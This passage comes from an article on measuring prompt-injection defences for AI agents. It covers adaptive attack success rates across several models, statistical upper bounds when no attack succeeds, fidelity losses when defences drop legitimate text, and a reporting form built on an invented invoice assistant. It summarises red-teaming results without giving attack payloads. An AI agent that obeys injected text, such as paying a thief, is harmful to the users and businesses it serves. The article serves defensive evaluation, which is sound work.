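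The adaptive coding test used Shade, a Gray Swan attacker that combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. With extended thinking, Shade succeeded 0.3% of the time with one attempt and 10.0% with 200. Without extended thinking, the rates were 0.7% and 17.5%. If the attempts had been independent, the rates with 200 attempts would have been about 45% and 75%, so success was again concentrated in a few scenarios.

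#### Results from 2026

VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, when the model was coding. When the same model used a computer through its screen with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result alone is therefore a poor guide to the risk of an agent that uses a screen.

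In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), Schneier quoted results for several newer models on a benchmark of indirect prompt injections.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Not given | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Not given | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
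| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 20.8% |

These models differ widely on the same test, and Opus 5 clearly improves on Opus 4.8. But Opus 5's 2.0% isn't comparable with the 63.0% for Opus 4.5, because the attacks and the number of attempts were different.

A low average attack success rate also doesn't mean that a model is hard to break at least once. VentureBeat describes a contest run by Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models. The lowest success rate for any model was 1.47%, yet participants broke every model. If they had divided the attacks equally, about 1,200 attacks would have succeeded even against the model with the lowest rate.

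The meaning of a success rate also depends on its denominator. Anthropic's post on browser agents describes a test in which an attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and reports that 1.4% of the attacks the agent encountered succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Each result covers 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, so this rate amounts to roughly 31 to 45 successes. These could all have occurred in one environment or been spread across more than twenty, so the rate doesn't show what share of the environments the attacker broke.

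### What zero successes mean

Suppose a tester runs $n$ independent attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The original AgentDojo has 629 security cases, and for that many trials the bound is about 0.48%. A defence with a perfect score might therefore still fail about once in 210 similar attacks.

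Even this bound is too optimistic for AgentDojo, because its cases aren't independent. They share only 27 attacker goals, and a tester often uses the same wording throughout. If all the cases with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the tester would in effect have 27 trials, and the upper bound would be 10.5%. The appropriate bound probably lies between the two.

Repeated attempts on one scenario create the same problem. In Anthropic's test of screen-operating agents, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even with 200 attempts per scenario. The other success rates at 200 attempts are all multiples of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios. Treating the 2,800 attempts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.11% on the success rate per attempt. But the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break within 200 attempts has an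 upper bound of 19%, because there are only 14 trials.

Anthropic concluded that the model had saturated this test and said it would develop stronger attacks. The next system card reported the 78.6% for Opus 4.6. Either the newer model was easier to attack or the test had become harder, or both. Either way, the earlier zero was a poor predictor of the later result.

The latest result of zero successful attacks is better supported. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios are independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%.

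None of these bounds applies to a new kind of attack, because they assume that future attacks are drawn at random from the same collection as the ones in the test. No interval around Meta SecAlign's 2% attack success rate on fixed attacks would have included the 96% that search later achieved. Testing more of the old attacks would only have narrowed the interval. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluation can't prove that a defence is robust.

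### Utility with and without an attack

The tester should first measure utility without any attack, because most email is harmless and any utility lost to the defence affects users every day. Policy checks in CaMeL and Progent, for instance, can prevent an agent from finishing many ordinary tasks. The tester should compare the defended agent's utility with the same agent's utility without the defence, since some tasks may be too hard for the agent anyway.

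Utility under attack can be much lower than utility on ordinary tasks. Suppose the invoice assistant stops whenever it detects an injection. It might complete 95% of ordinary tasks and have an attack success rate of zero, yet anyone could prevent a supplier from getting paid by sending a suspicious email. Only measuring utility under attack would expose this problem. But a tester who measured utility only under attack couldn't tell whether the attack or the defence had caused a failure.

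A single figure for utility under attack doesn't distinguish between an assistant that pays a thief and one that pays nobody, though the company can recover much more easily from the second failure. Testers should count the two outcomes separately. They should also count runs in which the assistant pays the right invoice and then does what the attacker wanted, since the user is least likely to notice those.

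### Defences that discard text the task needs

A defended model may finish its task but leave out part of the input. For example, it might drop "Please pay within 14 days and quote reference 4471" from a summary or translation of an invoice because the sentence looks like an instruction. An ordinary security test would count that as a success, since the model didn't obey the sentence.

Hermon and colleagues designed SecFid to detect such omissions. It contains 1,168 cases in which a model translates or edits a document, lists the names in it, or counts them. Each document contains a planted question, and the output shows what the model did with it. For example, if the task is to list universities and the planted question is about Stanford, a model that processes the question as data adds Stanford to the list, one that ignores it leaves Stanford out, and one that treats it as an instruction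 answers "California".

The researchers tested 48 combinations of models, settings and defences, and the table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. ISE marks each token's role in its embedding, and DefensiveTokens adds a few specially trained tokens to the prompt. An output can both process the question and answer it, or do neither, so the rows don't add up to 100%.

| Defence | Followed the planted text | Ignored it | Processed it as data |
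|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |

SecAlign and DefensiveTokens look almost equally secure when judged by attack success rate alone, but DefensiveTokens made the model ignore the text roughly twice as often. Where the undefended model had followed the planted question, the model processed the question correctly 54.0% of the time with SecAlign and 26.8% with DefensiveTokens. A company that translates contracts would want to know about this difference.

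Hermon and colleagues conclude that no combination achieved both high security and high fidelity. They define fidelity as 100% minus the share of outputs that ignored the text. This definition favours undefended models, because an output that obeys the planted text and fails at the task doesn't count as ignoring it. SecAlign reduced fidelity from 92.3% to 73.9%, although the model processed the text correctly more often than before. The share of outputs that process the text without obeying it is a better measure for most purposes, and they also report it for some comparisons.

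The trade-off may also come partly from how developers train these defences. The researchers trained the SecAlign model further to prefer processing the text over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which they had left out of this training, the share of outputs that processed the text rose from 43.2% to 80.6%, while the share that obeyed it stayed near 1%.

Similar omissions occur when agents use tools. In 252 scenarios with text planted in tool results, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never made the attacker's tool call. A test that reported only attack success would have ranked them equal, but their fidelity was 53.2%, 72.6% and 67.1% respectively.

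The attacks in this study were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model or the defence, so the security figures are probably too favourable. Hermon and colleagues do not establish how an adaptive attack would affect fidelity. An attacker might try to make the model drop text, for example by wording a contract's penalty clause to resemble an injection.

How much text a defence should discard depends on the cost of each mistake. If a passage is hostile with probability $\alpha$, an obeyed attack costs $C_{\text{sec}}$ and a wrongly dropped passage costs $C_{\text{fid}}$, Hermon and colleagues show that dropping it is cheaper when

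$$\alpha>\frac{C_{\text{fid}}}{C_{\text{fid}}+C_{\text{sec}}}.$$

Suppose a fraudulent payment costs the company \$5,000 and a missing payment reference costs \$50 of staff time. The model should drop any passage with more than about a 1% chance of being hostile. If program code blocks payments to strangers, an attack that the model obeys might cost only \$50 to sort out, and the threshold rises to 50%. Enforcing limits outside the model can therefore let it keep more of the text it needs.

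### A form for reporting results

Narisetty and colleagues explain that by "the defense held" they mean it "held against this test". A reader can interpret such a claim only if the tester describes the test. The form below describes the test for two claims about the invoice assistant, using invented figures. In this version of the assistant, code allows payments only to accounts in the supplier file, while the amount comes from the invoice.

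| Item | No email can get a stranger paid (invented figures) | Emails rarely cause an overpayment (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs assumed trusted | Supplier file, payment code | Supplier file, payment code, user's request |
| Channels attacked | Every channel that reaches the model, by replacing the model | Mail body and attachments |
| Channels not attacked | Any that can change the supplier file | Tool descriptions, stored memory, approval screen |
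| Attacker's knowledge | Full design and source code | Full design, plus every reply and tool call |
| Attacker's budget | 4,000 hostile payment calls | Two kinds of search with 500 attempts each per case, and 20 hours by hand |
| What counts as success | Money reaches an account outside the supplier file | A supplier receives more than the agreed amount |
| Attack success | 0 of 4,000 calls | 1 of 60 cases at one attempt, 4 at ten, 9 with the full budget |
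| Same attack without the defence | 4,000 of 4,000 calls | 41 of 60 cases with the full budget |
| Utility without attack | 184 of 200 tasks, compared with 190 without the defence | The same |
| Utility under attack | Not measured, because the test replaces the model | 47 of 60 tasks, with 9 overpayments and 4 invoices left unpaid |
| Proved or measured | Proved from the code, if the trusted inputs are intact | Measured |

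The attacks caused overpayments in 9 of 60 cases, a rate of 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 26%. The interval applies to similar cases attacked with the same methods and budget. It doesn't apply to attacks that plant a false note in the assistant's memory, because nobody tested that channel. The attacks succeeded far more often without the defence, which is some evidence that the defence helps.

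The claim about strangers rests on the proof. The 4,000 calls mainly test whether the running code matches the code in the proof, for instance whether it correctly handles an account number with extra spaces. Neither the proof nor the calls would cover a later version that lets the assistant update the supplier file from emails.
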